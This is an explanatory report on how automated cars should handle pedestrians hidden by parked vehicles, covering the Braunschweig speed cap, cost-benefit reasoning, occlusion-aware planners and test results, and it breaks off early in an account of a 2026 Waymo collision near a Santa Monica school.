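On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, in the form of a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method for validating vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a co-chair of the drafting group said in March that both texts relied more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

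A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, contrasts this approach with setting a single measure of performance. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show their systems pose no unreasonable safety risk and are at least as safe as a competent human driver.

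The UN Regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object.

Under a safety-case approach, a manufacturer has to defend its assumptions about hidden pedestrians with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. IEEE 2846 can help it list those assumptions, and IEEE 3321 can help it choose values for them. RSS could supply the rule for turning the assumptions into driving behaviour. The manufacturer would still have to show that collisions that are the pedestrian's fault under RSS are rare and mild enough for the remaining risk to be reasonable.

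## The Braunschweig speed limit for passing parked vehicles

Graubohm and his colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, whose criticisms of RSS appear above, also published their own model in 2023. They wanted to know how slowly a car would have to go if its designers allowed for hidden pedestrians without assuming the worst about them. Their model sets a top speed for an automated vehicle passing parked vehicles, and they express every assumption as a number that outsiders can check or change.

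The Braunschweig speed limit is set as if every hidden area big enough for a person contained someone about to cross. The car always obeys this limit.

### Deriving the cap

Suppose a pedestrian may step out just beyond the front of a parked vehicle. Let Δs be the distance from the moving car's bumper to the point where that person would enter its path. The car can stop in time if its stopping distance is shorter than Δs:

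v·t + v²/(2a) < Δs

Multiplying by 2a and adding t²a² to both sides makes the left side a perfect square, (v + t·a)². Taking the square root gives the cap:

v < √(t²a² + 2aΔs) − t·a

This is the earlier formula for the top speed within a known sight distance, with Δs as the distance.

For their main example, Graubohm and colleagues chose a reaction time of 1 second, braking of 6.5 m/s² and the factory standard's walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Perception software may need 0.4 seconds or less to classify and track someone who has just appeared, but the full second also covers the delay before the brakes act and allows for a real car slowing down later than the speed limit falls. The last two columns below show how much the cap depends on these choices.

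| Distance to the crossing point | Main example | Reaction time of 0.4 s | Braking of 1 m/s², as on a wintry road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10.9 m/s (24 mph) | 13.7 m/s | 5.4 m/s |
| 10 m | 6.6 m/s (15 mph) | 9.1 m/s | 3.6 m/s |
| 5 m | 3.9 m/s (9 mph) | 5.9 m/s | 2.3 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.8 m/s (4 mph) | 3.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s |

The cap applies only if a person could reach the car's path before the front of the car has gone by. If the person is a distance d from the path and moves at speed p, that condition is:

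d/p ≤ Δs/v

When the condition fails, the person can at worst run into the side of the car. Slowing down does not rule that out, since people can run into even a stationary car.

### Three recreational vehicles in a narrow street

In the first simulation, the car passed a large parked recreational vehicle, leaving a 1-metre gap, on a road with a 50 km/h limit. It had to start slowing about 20 metres before it reached the vehicle, and for a short stretch the speed cap was below 1 m/s.

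In the second, harder simulation, a concept vehicle 2.1 metres wide had to pass three recreational vehicles with only 0.325 metres of clearance because of oncoming traffic. The speed limit was 30 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues compared a car that ignored occlusions with one that used the main example's numbers and another that made the extreme assumptions of very slow reactions, black ice and sprinting pedestrians.

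| | Occlusions ignored | Main example | Extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest speed cap | none | 0.46 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |
| Average speed while passing | 8.33 m/s | 2.86 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| Average speed over the whole stretch | 8.33 m/s | 4.82 m/s | 1.84 m/s |
| Total travel time | 16.8 s | 29.1 s | 76.0 s |

A speed of 0.46 m/s is about 1 mph. At the extreme cap of 0.0064 m/s, a car would take more than two and a half minutes to move one metre.

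Graubohm and colleagues describe the braking as extremely uncomfortable. Under the formula, a car has to brake at about 3.7 m/s² to follow the cap down from 30 km/h. That is more than half of its assumed emergency braking, even though there is almost never anyone hidden behind the parked vehicle.

Much of the delay comes from ruling out even very slow collisions. The experts in *Gadsby* expected little injury below about 10 mph. A cap that allowed impacts up to that speed would never force the car to go slower than that, and would probably remove more than half the time lost beside the parked vehicles. But a car can still run over a small child at 10 mph, and whoever chose that cap would be accepting that risk.

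### Why clearance and sensor position matter so much

A car that obeys the cap is always at least t + v/(2a) seconds from the crossing point. If a hidden person would need longer than that to reach the car's path, the cap no longer applies. Setting the two times equal gives the lowest speed the rule can impose, 2a(d/p − t). The table uses the main example's reaction time and braking, and starts from a limit of 50 km/h.

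| Distance from the hidden person to the car's path | Lowest speed, person walking at 1.6 m/s | Lowest speed, child running at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | crawls until it can see | crawls until it can see |
| 2 m | 12 km/h | crawls until it can see |
| 2.5 m | 26 km/h | crawls until it can see |
| 3 m | 41 km/h | 4 km/h |
| 3.5 m | no slowing needed | 12 km/h |
| 5 m | no slowing needed | 37 km/h |

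Increasing the clearance from 2 metres to 2.5 more than doubles the permitted speed. Graubohm and colleagues cite earlier work from their institute that found extra clearance to be the most important measure against occlusions. They tested narrow passes because streets and oncoming traffic often leave no room for wider ones. On such a street, a car might lose less time by waiting for oncoming traffic to clear and then passing wide than by creeping past.

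The sensor's position determines how soon the car can see round the parked vehicle. The model includes this in d, the shortest distance at which a person could still be completely hidden:

d = c + w·(c + y)/(Δs − x)

Here c is the clearance and w is the width of a person. The sensor is y metres in from the side of the car nearest the parked vehicle and x metres ahead of the bumper, so x is negative for a sensor behind the bumper. As the car gets closer, Δs shrinks and d grows, because anyone still out of view must be standing further from the road.

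Suppose the clearance is 1 metre, the person is half a metre wide and the sensor is 1 metre in from the side. If the sensor is on the bumper, the speed cap falls to 1.2 m/s and then stops applying about 1.3 metres before the crossing point. If the sensor is 1.5 metres further back, behind the windscreen, the cap applies almost until the bumper reaches the crossing point and falls to about 0.1 m/s.

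Parked recreational vehicles are especially bad because no sensor on a car can see over them. A roof sensor could often see over an ordinary parked car with a low bonnet and rule out a hidden person well before reaching it.

### People the car could still hit

Even the cautious car in the main example could hit someone. Braking can be weaker than 1 m/s² in winter, and people can run at more than 10 m/s. Children on bicycles or roller skates can go even faster, and a child might jump out of one of the parked cars.

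The condition for applying the cap adds a risk because it assumes that a hidden person would walk. If the person would have to cover 3.3 metres to reach the car's path, a car doing 50 km/h barely has to slow down, because somebody walking could not get there in time. But a child running at 10 km/h could, and if the child set off when the car was 20 metres away, the car would hit the child at about 38 km/h despite obeying the rule throughout.

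The assumed speed of the hidden person therefore matters a great deal, but other engineers have described it without giving a number. *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users* (Gassmann, 2022), a set of workshop slides on RSS, proposes that any occluded position might contain someone moving at any "reasonably foreseeable" speed. A five-year-old's running speed surely qualifies. If designers used it in place of 1.6 m/s, the car would crawl past parked vehicles at clearances where it can now do 26 km/h.

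### What the delay is worth

The simulation gives a figure for B, the burden in the Hand formula. Slowing down for the three recreational vehicles added 12.3 seconds to the drive. At $20 an hour, that time is worth about 7 cents for a car with one person in it.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a figure for L of $14.2 million per death. This "value of a statistical life" is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, added up until the reductions equal one death. Dividing 7 cents by $14.2 million gives about 1 in 210 million. Under the formula, a designer who leaves out the precaution is negligent if slowing down would have cut the chance of a death by more than that on each pass.

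This calculation is only illustrative. It combines American values with a German simulation of an unusually tight street, and the answer changes with what one counts:

- Passengers: the US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses $21.80 an hour and an average of 1.52 people per car.
- Following traffic: each car stuck behind loses time too, which is the kind of cost that Perry says courts leave out.
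- Injuries: the US Department of Transportation (2024) valued an incapacitating injury at $1,254,700, when its figure for a death was $13.2 million. In Britain about 14 pedestrians are seriously injured for each one killed, so counting serious injuries more than doubles the harm per death, if the British and American categories roughly match.

| What the calculation includes | Cost of one pass | Break-even cut in the chance of a death |
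|---|---|---|
| One occupant at $20 an hour | 7 cents | 1 in 210 million |
| Average occupancy at $21.80 an hour | 11 cents | 1 in 120 million |
| The same, with four cars held up behind | 57 cents | 1 in 24 million |
| One occupant at $20 an hour, counting serious injuries | 7 cents | 1 in 490 million |
| Four cars held up behind, counting serious injuries | 57 cents | 1 in 57 million |

The hidden person is often a child, and American regulators have disagreed about whether that should raise L. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult figure. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, it withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had seen "no sound rationale" for its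 approach. Doubling L would halve the break-even probability, a smaller effect than that of having four cars waiting behind.

The formula is more useful for comparing one level of caution with the next. Going from the main example to the extreme assumptions adds another 46.9 seconds, worth 26 cents for one occupant. To justify that, the extra caution would have to cut the chance of a death by a further 1 in 54 million, nearly four times the reduction required for the first step. But the additional people it protects are sprinters and pedestrians on black ice, who are much rarer than walkers on a dry road. A designer could accept the first step and reject the second, at least when it is too warm for ice.

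### How often people emerge from behind parked vehicles

Police records give some idea of the harm. The British government factsheet *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2024) lists 1,832 pedestrians in fatal or serious collisions between 2019 and 2023, about 366 a year, whom police judged to have crossed where a stationary or parked vehicle masked them. Transport Scotland's *Contributory Factors* lists the same factor for 13 per cent of pedestrians in reported accidents.

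These figures are casualty counts. The factsheets don't report how often drivers pass parked vehicles without anyone stepping out, which we would also need to calculate a probability per pass.

A rough calculation shows how the answer depends on the number of rows drivers pass. If about 7 per cent of those 366 people died, the same share as among all killed or seriously injured pedestrians, the harm comes to about $750 million a year at the American values for 2023. If crawling past parked vehicles prevented all of that harm and cost 7 cents for each row of three, it would be worth doing for up to 11 billion rows a year. Britain has about 40 million motor vehicles, so that is roughly five rows per vehicle per week.

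The true harm is probably larger. The next edition, *Reported road casualties in Great Britain* (2025), covers 2020 to 2024. In those years, police recorded at least one factor for 12,778 pedestrians in fatal or serious collisions, but the adjusted total of pedestrians killed or seriously injured was nearly 29,000. If the unrecorded cases were similar, the break-even point would rise to about 12 rows a week. According to the factsheet, the factors also largely reflect the reporting officer's opinion, often without extensive investigation.

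Many town drivers pass more than 12 rows of parked vehicles a week, though usually with more than 0.325 metres of clearance and so with less delay. On these numbers, a rule that made cars crawl past every parked vehicle would probably fail the Hand test, but one that applied only outside a primary school at the end of the school day might pass easily, because a child is presumably many times more likely than average to step out there. British judges have reached a similar position by looking for warning signs such as groups of children.

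The Braunschweig model starts by assuming that every occlusion contains someone. In *Risk assessment for autonomous vehicles in occluded areas*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Andersson and Hellring (2025) instead place hidden road users only where they are likely to be. They argue that unrealistic assumptions make a car drive too conservatively, which can itself cause accidents because other drivers do not expect it. Their argument is a reason to doubt the Braunschweig assumption. However, their method needs a good estimate of where people are likely to be, so it would be least reliable for a child in a place where children rarely go. They checked its results by inspection in six scenarios, four of them from real traffic.

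An automated fleet could collect the missing data by logging every parked vehicle it passes and every person who emerges, including those who stop at the edge of the lane. After enough passes, the operator would have a better estimate of P than any driver or court has had.

### Who should choose the assumptions

Graubohm and colleagues concluded that their speed cap does not solve the problem, because it would probably disrupt traffic unacceptably and would still leave some people unprotected. They wrote that either cities could change their streets so that nobody can step out from cover right beside moving traffic, or the public could agree that some of these collisions will remain unavoidable. They considered the second decision "definitely beyond the competence of the developers" and called for a public debate.

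Courts have already made part of this decision. In *Kite v Nolan*, they did not require the driver to go slower than 5 mph, and no driver in the British cases described earlier lost for failing to slow to 1 mph beside a parked vehicle with no sign of a child. A developer who adopted the main example's numbers would be requiring much more caution than those courts did.

But those rulings do not specify what walking speed or braking rate to assume, so the car's designers have to get those numbers elsewhere.

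*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025), which has a lawyer among its co-authors, found that two regulations in the European rules treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a competent and careful human driver. These are UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that still need a driver to be available, and the EU's 2022 regulation. Neither defines risk itself. Both accept some residual risk, which leaves developers room to balance safety against mobility.

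The benchmark rules out some answers. Graubohm and colleagues concede that even prudent drivers do not usually pass parked vehicles extremely slowly, so a car that passed them at 15 mph might well meet the benchmark. But because the benchmark concerns the "overall level of risk", it has the same weakness as Diamantis's proposal. A manufacturer could let its cars pass parked vans too fast and make up for it with fewer collisions at junctions.

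Governments also openly assign dollar values to time and lives. One of the US Department of Transportation's training examples is a railway crossing where 1,000 cars a day wait two minutes each and seven people have died in ten years. The department values the lost time at $403,155 a year and the deaths at $9.59 million a year. So officials have already set B and L for road projects, and a regulator could apply the same values to parked vans.

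Graubohm and colleagues are right that nobody has set the remaining numbers, although the law leaves developers less freedom than their conclusion suggests. Public debate seems unlikely to settle what pedestrian speed or braking rate to assume. A regulator could more realistically limit how often a fleet may injure people who emerge from cover, and require operators to publish data showing whether they meet that limit. Developers would then choose the assumptions, and would have to change them if injuries exceeded the limit.

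Later work from Braunschweig has moved towards making developers state the occlusion problem. Nolte, Salem and colleagues wrote *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) with engineers from Mercedes-Benz, the truck maker MAN and other companies. They used a pedestrian between parked vehicles as a worked example of a safety analysis. They identified the dangerous behaviour as staying in lane at an "inadequate speed" and traced it to a specification that never mentioned occluded areas. That gap could arise whether programmers wrote the driving software by hand or trained it on data. For trained software, they derived a requirement that the training data must contain labelled occlusions.

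The example's safety goal is that "collisions with vulnerable road users must be prevented", which the 2023 simulations had shown to be unachievable at any practical speed. The example leaves out the risk assessment because demonstrating the method did not require exact numbers, so it does not establish what speed would have been adequate.

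## Planners that keep track of what could be hidden

A car that obeys the Braunschweig speed limit treats every hidden area as occupied, even if its sensors detected nobody there a second earlier. More elaborate motion planners, the programs that choose a vehicle's path and speed several times a second, keep track of where a hidden road user could be as the view changes.

Driverless cars have already hit road users who came out from behind other vehicles. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three such collisions involving Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. In one, in San Francisco in February 2024, a delivery truck had hidden a cyclist. The reports mention only minor injuries.

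Engineers have built two main families of planner for these situations:

- Set-based planners compute the reachable set of every possible hidden road user, meaning all the places that person or vehicle could get to in the next few seconds. The car may proceed only if it can still stop safely whatever emerges. The safety claim is absolute, but it depends on the limits that the designers set on how hidden road users move.
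- Probabilistic planners estimate how likely hidden road users are and weigh the chance of a collision against the delay. The claim is that the risk stays low or below a chosen level, and it depends on the probabilities being right.

### Always having a safe stop ready

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes an early set-based method. The software places a virtual vehicle at each edge of the sensors' view from which a real one could enter the car's path. Each virtual vehicle represents every possible position along that edge, a range of directions, and all speeds up to a realistic maximum, such as 110 per cent of the speed limit. The software then calculates the area the vehicle could occupy at each moment, rounding outwards so that any error makes the area too large.

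In the safety argument, each planning cycle builds on the one before. The car starts in a state from which it can stop safely. In every cycle, the software looks for a short stretch of driving that ends in another such state. If it finds one, the car drives it; otherwise, the car makes the stop that the software planned in the previous cycle. The car therefore never has to look for an escape after a hidden vehicle appears.

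Orzechowski and colleagues left out hidden vehicles whose drivers would be to blame for a crash, such as those speeding wildly. As with Mobileye's RSS, the automated car would not be at fault if such a vehicle hit it, but its passengers could still be hurt.

### What an earlier view rules out

If a stretch of road was empty a second ago, any vehicle there now must have entered since. Van der Ploeg, Nyberg and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark*, turn this into a procedure on a map divided into small squares:

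1. At the start, mark every square that the sensors cannot fully see as possibly occupied, provided a road user of the relevant type could be there.
2. At the next update, spread the marks by the distance a road user could have covered in the meantime. Marks for pedestrians spread in all directions, and marks for vehicles spread only along the lane.
3. Remove the marks from every square that the sensors can now see is empty.
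4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at each update.

In symbols, if H is the set of places that could be hiding someone, then:

H(now) = places reachable from H(last update) ∩ places out of view now

To predict the next few seconds, the software repeats step 2 alone, because it has no future views with which to remove any marks.

Suppose a car approaching a junction sees that the last 40 metres of a one-way side street are empty, and then a bus blocks the view. If vehicles there travel at up to 50 km/h, one could get at most 14 metres into that stretch in the first second, so the 26 metres nearest the junction must still be empty. After two seconds, only 12 metres are certain to be empty. After about three, a vehicle could be anywhere in the stretch.

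Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, measured how much this kind of memory helps in eight scenes from Waymo's recorded driving data. They generated several thousand possible hidden road users per scene and discarded those the car would have seen earlier. Using 20 past frames (about two seconds of recording) instead of one removed another 18 per cent of the candidates on average. The figure was slightly higher for pedestrians, at 22 per cent, because they cannot have come far in two seconds. The reduction ranged from under 5 per cent to 35 per cent between scenes, and was lowest where the same areas had stayed hidden throughout.

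That variation matters for the parked van because the ground just beyond its front bumper usually stays out of view for the whole approach, so the car has no earlier view to use. Until the car draws level, it can't rule out a child who has been standing there all along. The method also assumes that people enter a hidden area from its edges, so it would miss someone who gets out of a parked car.

Memory of earlier observations can save a planner time at junctions without weakening the safety argument, because it rules out only road users who could not exist under the planner's assumptions. In *Foresee the Unseen*, Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) found that memory significantly reduced the time a simulated car needed to cross several junctions, "at no expense of safety".

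### Slowing down before the top of a hill

Nyberg and colleagues combined this tracking with a planner that also takes account of what the car will be able to see later. In each cycle, the software builds a tree of possible speed profiles for the next five seconds. It keeps a branch only if the branch meets two conditions:

- Hope: the car avoids every visible road user if they all move as predicted and nobody emerges from an occlusion.
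- Prepare: at the end of each segment, the car could still brake to a stop without hitting anyone, wherever the visible and hidden road users might have gone by then.

The software then chooses the branch that best balances a smooth ride with the desired speed. The car can therefore drive as though the hidden area is empty, as long as it could cope if someone were there.

They tested the planner in a simulation of a single lane over the crest of a hill. The car's sensors cover 50 metres of road at first, but only 15 metres near the top. The car starts at 14 m/s and aims for 15 m/s (34 mph). It can brake at 5 m/s², after a delay of 0.2 seconds. From 15 m/s it would need 25.5 metres to stop. To stop within 15 metres, it can go no faster than about 11.3 m/s (25 mph).

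Nyberg and colleagues ran three versions of the planner, both with an empty road and with a stationary vehicle just over the crest.

| Planner | Road empty | Stationary vehicle over the crest |
|---|---|---|
| Hope condition only | Stays close to the desired speed | Cannot stop in time |
| Hope condition plus a separate safety filter | Brakes hard after about 2 seconds, then accelerates rapidly until the filter steps in again | Stops just in time |
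| Hope and prepare conditions | Slows early and smoothly | Stops in time |

The filter checks the chosen plan against possible hidden vehicles and overrides it if the car could no longer stop. This prevents the crash, but the car brakes at the last moment because the planner did not account for the crest when it chose the speed. Under the prepare condition, the planner abandons the fast profiles early.

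The result shows that the method can work on one simple simulated road. Nyberg and colleagues guarantee safety only against hidden road users who follow the traffic rules, and they assume that the sensors correctly detect everything in view. In the simulation, other vehicles may stop or drive forwards but never come towards the car, so the guarantee would not cover an oncoming driver overtaking at the crest.

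### Weighing hidden road users by likelihood

Many probabilistic planners use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for making decisions with incomplete information. Engineers specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, how each action changes the state, what the sensors would detect in each state, and the penalty for each outcome. The planner assigns a probability to each state, updates those probabilities after each observation, and picks the action with the lowest expected penalty over the period ahead.

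This is close to applying the Hand formula many times a second, with delay as the burden and expected harm as P multiplied by L. A POMDP can also assign value to looking. For example, edging forward takes a second or two but may reveal that the road is empty, so the car can then go faster.

A planner can also update these probabilities based on what visible drivers do. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a method for inferring unseen vehicles this way. Suppose a planner puts the chance of a car approaching behind a building at 1 per cent. A visible driver with an apparently clear road then waits instead of turning. If drivers wait 90 per cent of the time when a car is coming and 10 per cent of the time otherwise, the chance rises to about 8 per cent.

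Other probabilistic methods are simpler. Park, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, converted the risk into a speed limit that any planner can obey. They assumed that a hidden vehicle was equally likely to be anywhere in the hidden stretch of lane and to have any speed up to a maximum. From this they calculated how many of the possible vehicles could reach each point on the car's route in time to matter, and gave longer hidden stretches more weight because they are more likely to contain someone. They treated pedestrians similarly, as walking straight towards the route. If r is the total risk at a spot, the speed limit there is:

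v = v_max − (v_max − v_min) × (r − r_low) / (r_high − r_low)

Below r_low the planner sets no special limit, and above r_high the limit stays at v_min. The designers choose all four constants. The result is a risk score, not a measured probability, because nobody counted how often vehicles or pedestrians emerge.

Park and colleagues ran five simulated scenarios 500 times each, with a hidden road user on a conflicting path. They compared their method with a planner that ignored occlusions and with an earlier set-based method.

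| Scenario | Collisions, occlusions ignored | Collisions, Park and colleagues | Collisions, set-based | Runs in which the set-based car froze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 6.0% | 0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 (hidden pedestrians) | 24.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 97.8% |

In the pedestrian scenario, the risk-based speed limit more than halved the collisions and added only 1.2 seconds to a 12.6-second drive. But one run in ten still ended in a collision. On a real street, that rate would apply only to the rare occasions when somebody steps out.

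Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, let the designer set the tolerated risk directly. Let Ψ be the probability that the car has no collision over a chosen period, such as the next 10 seconds, and let ε be the tolerance. The controller must choose its acceleration so that:

rate of change of Ψ ≥ −0.2 × (Ψ − (1 − ε))

With a tolerance of 5 per cent, Ψ should stay at 95 per cent or above. When Ψ is at 99 per cent, it may fall by at most 0.8 percentage points a second. At 95 per cent it may not fall at all, and at 93 per cent it must rise. Wang and colleagues prove that the car stays within the tolerance if it starts there and the assumed model of pedestrians is correct.

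They estimated Ψ by simulating many drives from each starting position and speed. In their test, a parked truck hid pedestrians who crossed at 1 m/s. The first typically crossed within a few seconds, and later ones followed about six seconds apart. These are the results for a car that started 120 metres from the junction at 6 m/s, with 50 trials per method.

| Method | Trials without a collision | Travel time |
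|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 5% tolerance | 98% | 23.5 s |
| Brakes whenever it detects any hidden risk | 98% | 31.4 s |
| Always stops at the junction | 96% | 28.8 s |
| Set-based planner | 90% | 29.2 s |
| Learned driving system (TransFuser) | 70% | 19.1 s |
| Constant speed | 74% | 9.3 s |

Fifty trials are too few to confirm the tolerance, because a method with a true collision rate of 6 per cent would have about a one-in-five chance of colliding no more than once. Wang and colleagues attribute the set-based planner's collisions to an inaccurate model of how the car itself moves, so its guarantee failed even though the pedestrians never exceeded the speed it allowed for.

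### Testing planners on hidden hazards

Researchers who test planners on recorded traffic have few examples of hidden road users to work with. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, add them to Waymo's recordings by computer. Their system controls both the exposure time, when a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle comes into view, and the later moment when it would collide with a reference car that does not react to it. They then try up to 1,316 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering on the reference car and sort the tests into two main kinds:

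- Reactive: at least one manoeuvre avoids the collision if the car begins it at exposure. The test measures how well a planner responds to what it can see.
- Anticipatory: no manoeuvre begun at exposure works, but one would if the car had been able to see through the obstruction earlier. The test measures whether the planner slowed down or took other care in advance.

They tested five planners. The ordinary one follows simple rules and responds only to visible traffic. The conservative one uses the same rules but aims for 30 per cent of the usual speed. The occlusion-aware one adds virtual hazards near parked vehicles and crossing lanes. PDM-Closed generates several possible paths and scores them, and LatentDriver learned to drive from data. The table gives collision rates, with the number of tests in each heading.

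| Planner | Anticipatory, pedestrians (61) | Anticipatory, cyclists (53) | Anticipatory, vehicles (31) | Reactive, pedestrians (216) | Reactive, cyclists (213) | Reactive, vehicles (55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6.5% | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Conservative | 11.6% | 21.2% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Occlusion-aware | 23.7% | 32.6% | 16.0% | 0.4% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
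| PDM-Closed | 83.8% | 87.9% | 69.4% | 26.0% | 32.4% | 34.9% |
| LatentDriver | 73.9% | 79.2% | 90.3% | 69.7% | 76.8% | 71.2% |

The ordinary planner's 100 per cent is less damning than it looks, because the planner drives much like the reference car. An Anticipatory test is defined as one in which the reference car could not have avoided the collision after exposure. Such tests are also rare, making up less than 1 per cent of the generated pedestrian encounters in one large batch, although that share depends on how much reaction time the researchers requested.

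Driving slowly prevented more collisions than modelling hidden hazards did. With no hidden road user present, the conservative car, which simply drove slowly, covered 24 metres in four seconds in the pedestrian scenes, compared with 17 metres for the occlusion-aware car and 41 metres for the ordinary car. In the vehicle scenes, the occlusion-aware car covered 49 metres and the conservative car 37, so modelling the hazards saved time over driving slowly only in those scenes.

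The conservative car's collision rates are low partly because of how the test works. Many hidden road users move on a fixed timetable, so a slow car may arrive after they have crossed. Others start moving only when the car's position and speed meet a set condition, which may never happen. Ma and colleagues count neither outcome as a successful response, and on that stricter measure the conservative car succeeded in only 6 per cent of the Anticipatory pedestrian tests. On a real road, arriving later protects pedestrians who are already crossing, but someone else may step out in the meantime.

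LatentDriver often failed even when it had time to react. Making the obstructions transparent did not change its collision rate in the Anticipatory tests. Ma and colleagues think this is probably because the planner receives data only on road users inside a box 80 metres by 20 metres, which may leave out someone the sensors can detect.

A planner that fails a Reactive test is like the driver in *Richardson v Butcher*, who looked too late. A planner that fails an Anticipatory test is more like the driver in *Toropdar*, who could not have stopped by the time the boy appeared but should have slowed down earlier. Ma and colleagues found that reducing the reference car's desired speed by a fifth turned about half of the Anticipatory pedestrian and cyclist tests into Reactive ones. A modest reduction in speed can thus give a car a chance to react in time, though a court would still have to decide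 whether the law required the lower speed.

### Cars that cannot move until they can see

The set-based car that Park and colleagues tested had no collisions, but it nearly always froze in the pedestrian scenario. A car at a blind corner must move forward to see round it. If a hidden road user could reach the space just ahead, a strict planner will not move the car forward until it has seen round the corner. The car then waits indefinitely, unless the obstruction moves or someone takes over.

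Designers can break the deadlock by relaxing the rule. Park and colleagues set a minimum speed, v_min, so the car keeps creeping forward however high the risk score. Van der Ploeg and colleagues penalize entering a possibly occupied area instead of forbidding it, so the planner can accept some risk to make progress. Both methods give up the absolute guarantee. Better tracking can sometimes avoid the deadlock and keep the guarantee by showing that part of the hidden area must be empty.

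Milder overcaution has drawbacks too. After Ma and colleagues trained LatentDriver on examples of safe responses to hidden hazards, its collision rate in the Reactive tests was 24 per cent, compared with 78 per cent after equivalent training on ordinary driving. But it travelled 58 metres instead of 71 in eight seconds with no hidden hazard present, and its contacts with other road users rose from 0.4 to 4.6 per cent of tests. Some of those contacts may be artificial, because recorded traffic cannot brake for a car that slows unexpectedly.

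### Rare events that sampling misses

Solving a POMDP exactly is impractical in traffic, so most planners sample a limited number of possible futures. Nyberg and colleagues note that such methods have difficulty handling rare events safely. Suppose a child is about to step out from behind one parked van in 100,000. If the planner samples 1,000 futures, there is only about a 1 per cent chance that any of them includes a child. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the planner chooses its speed as if no child could be there.

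Engineers can sample dangerous futures more often and give each one less weight to compensate, but they have to know in advance which futures are dangerous. Estimates like those of Wang and colleagues also need many more samples when the tolerance is small. For every combination of position and speed, confirming a tolerance of 5 per cent takes hundreds of simulated drives, and confirming one in a million takes millions.

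Searching for the worst case does not fully solve this. Tan and colleagues looked for hidden vehicles that would hit the car on its planned path. They found such a vehicle in six of the eight scenes, and in each of those the car could still have avoided it. They found none in the other two, but note that a limited search cannot prove that none exists.

### Where the planner separates real risks from mere possibilities

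A set-based planner does not distinguish between likely and unlikely hidden people. It slows as much for a van outside a primary school at leaving time as for the same van at three in the morning. British judges treat those situations differently because they ask whether a careful driver would have seen a real risk or a mere possibility.

The planner still doesn't account for possibilities outside its assumed limits. If it assumes that vehicles follow the direction of the lane, it makes no allowance for a cyclist riding the wrong way down a one-way street. If it assumes that pedestrians move at no more than 1 m/s, as the set-based planner in the tests by Wang and colleagues did, a running child can come from well outside the area it checked. Both are common in towns, so a court could easily find that a careful designer should have allowed for them. The mathematical proof would not help the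 developer, because it takes those limits as given.

Probabilistic planners can come closer to the judges' approach, since a group of children or a school sign can raise the estimated chance that someone will step out. But neither of the two methods described above uses such clues. Park and colleagues spread hidden vehicles evenly along the lane, and Wang and colleagues send out pedestrians on a fixed random schedule. A designer using either method would have to add these clues, which usually decide the British cases, and then choose how much risk to tolerate.

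A designer could also combine the two families by guaranteeing that the car can stop for hidden people when there is specific reason to expect them, and using probabilities for the rest. The clearest case is a child whom the sensors detected walking behind a parked van a moment ago. The planner by Nyberg and colleagues already keeps track of road users who pass out of view, so it would be ready to stop for that child. A British judge would very probably call the child a real risk. The combined planner would still use probabilities for most parked vans with no sign of anyone nearby.

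## The Waymo collision near a Santa Monica school

At about 8.30 a.m. on Friday 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl who had come out from behind a stopped SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Her injuries were minor. Waymo said its car had done better than a human driver could have, and critics replied that the car should already have been going slower.

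### What happened on 24th Street

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, released a preliminary account on 3 March. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was empty. It had just dropped off a passenger at a stop sign in front of the school, on Pearl Street, and had turned left, north onto 24th Street. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

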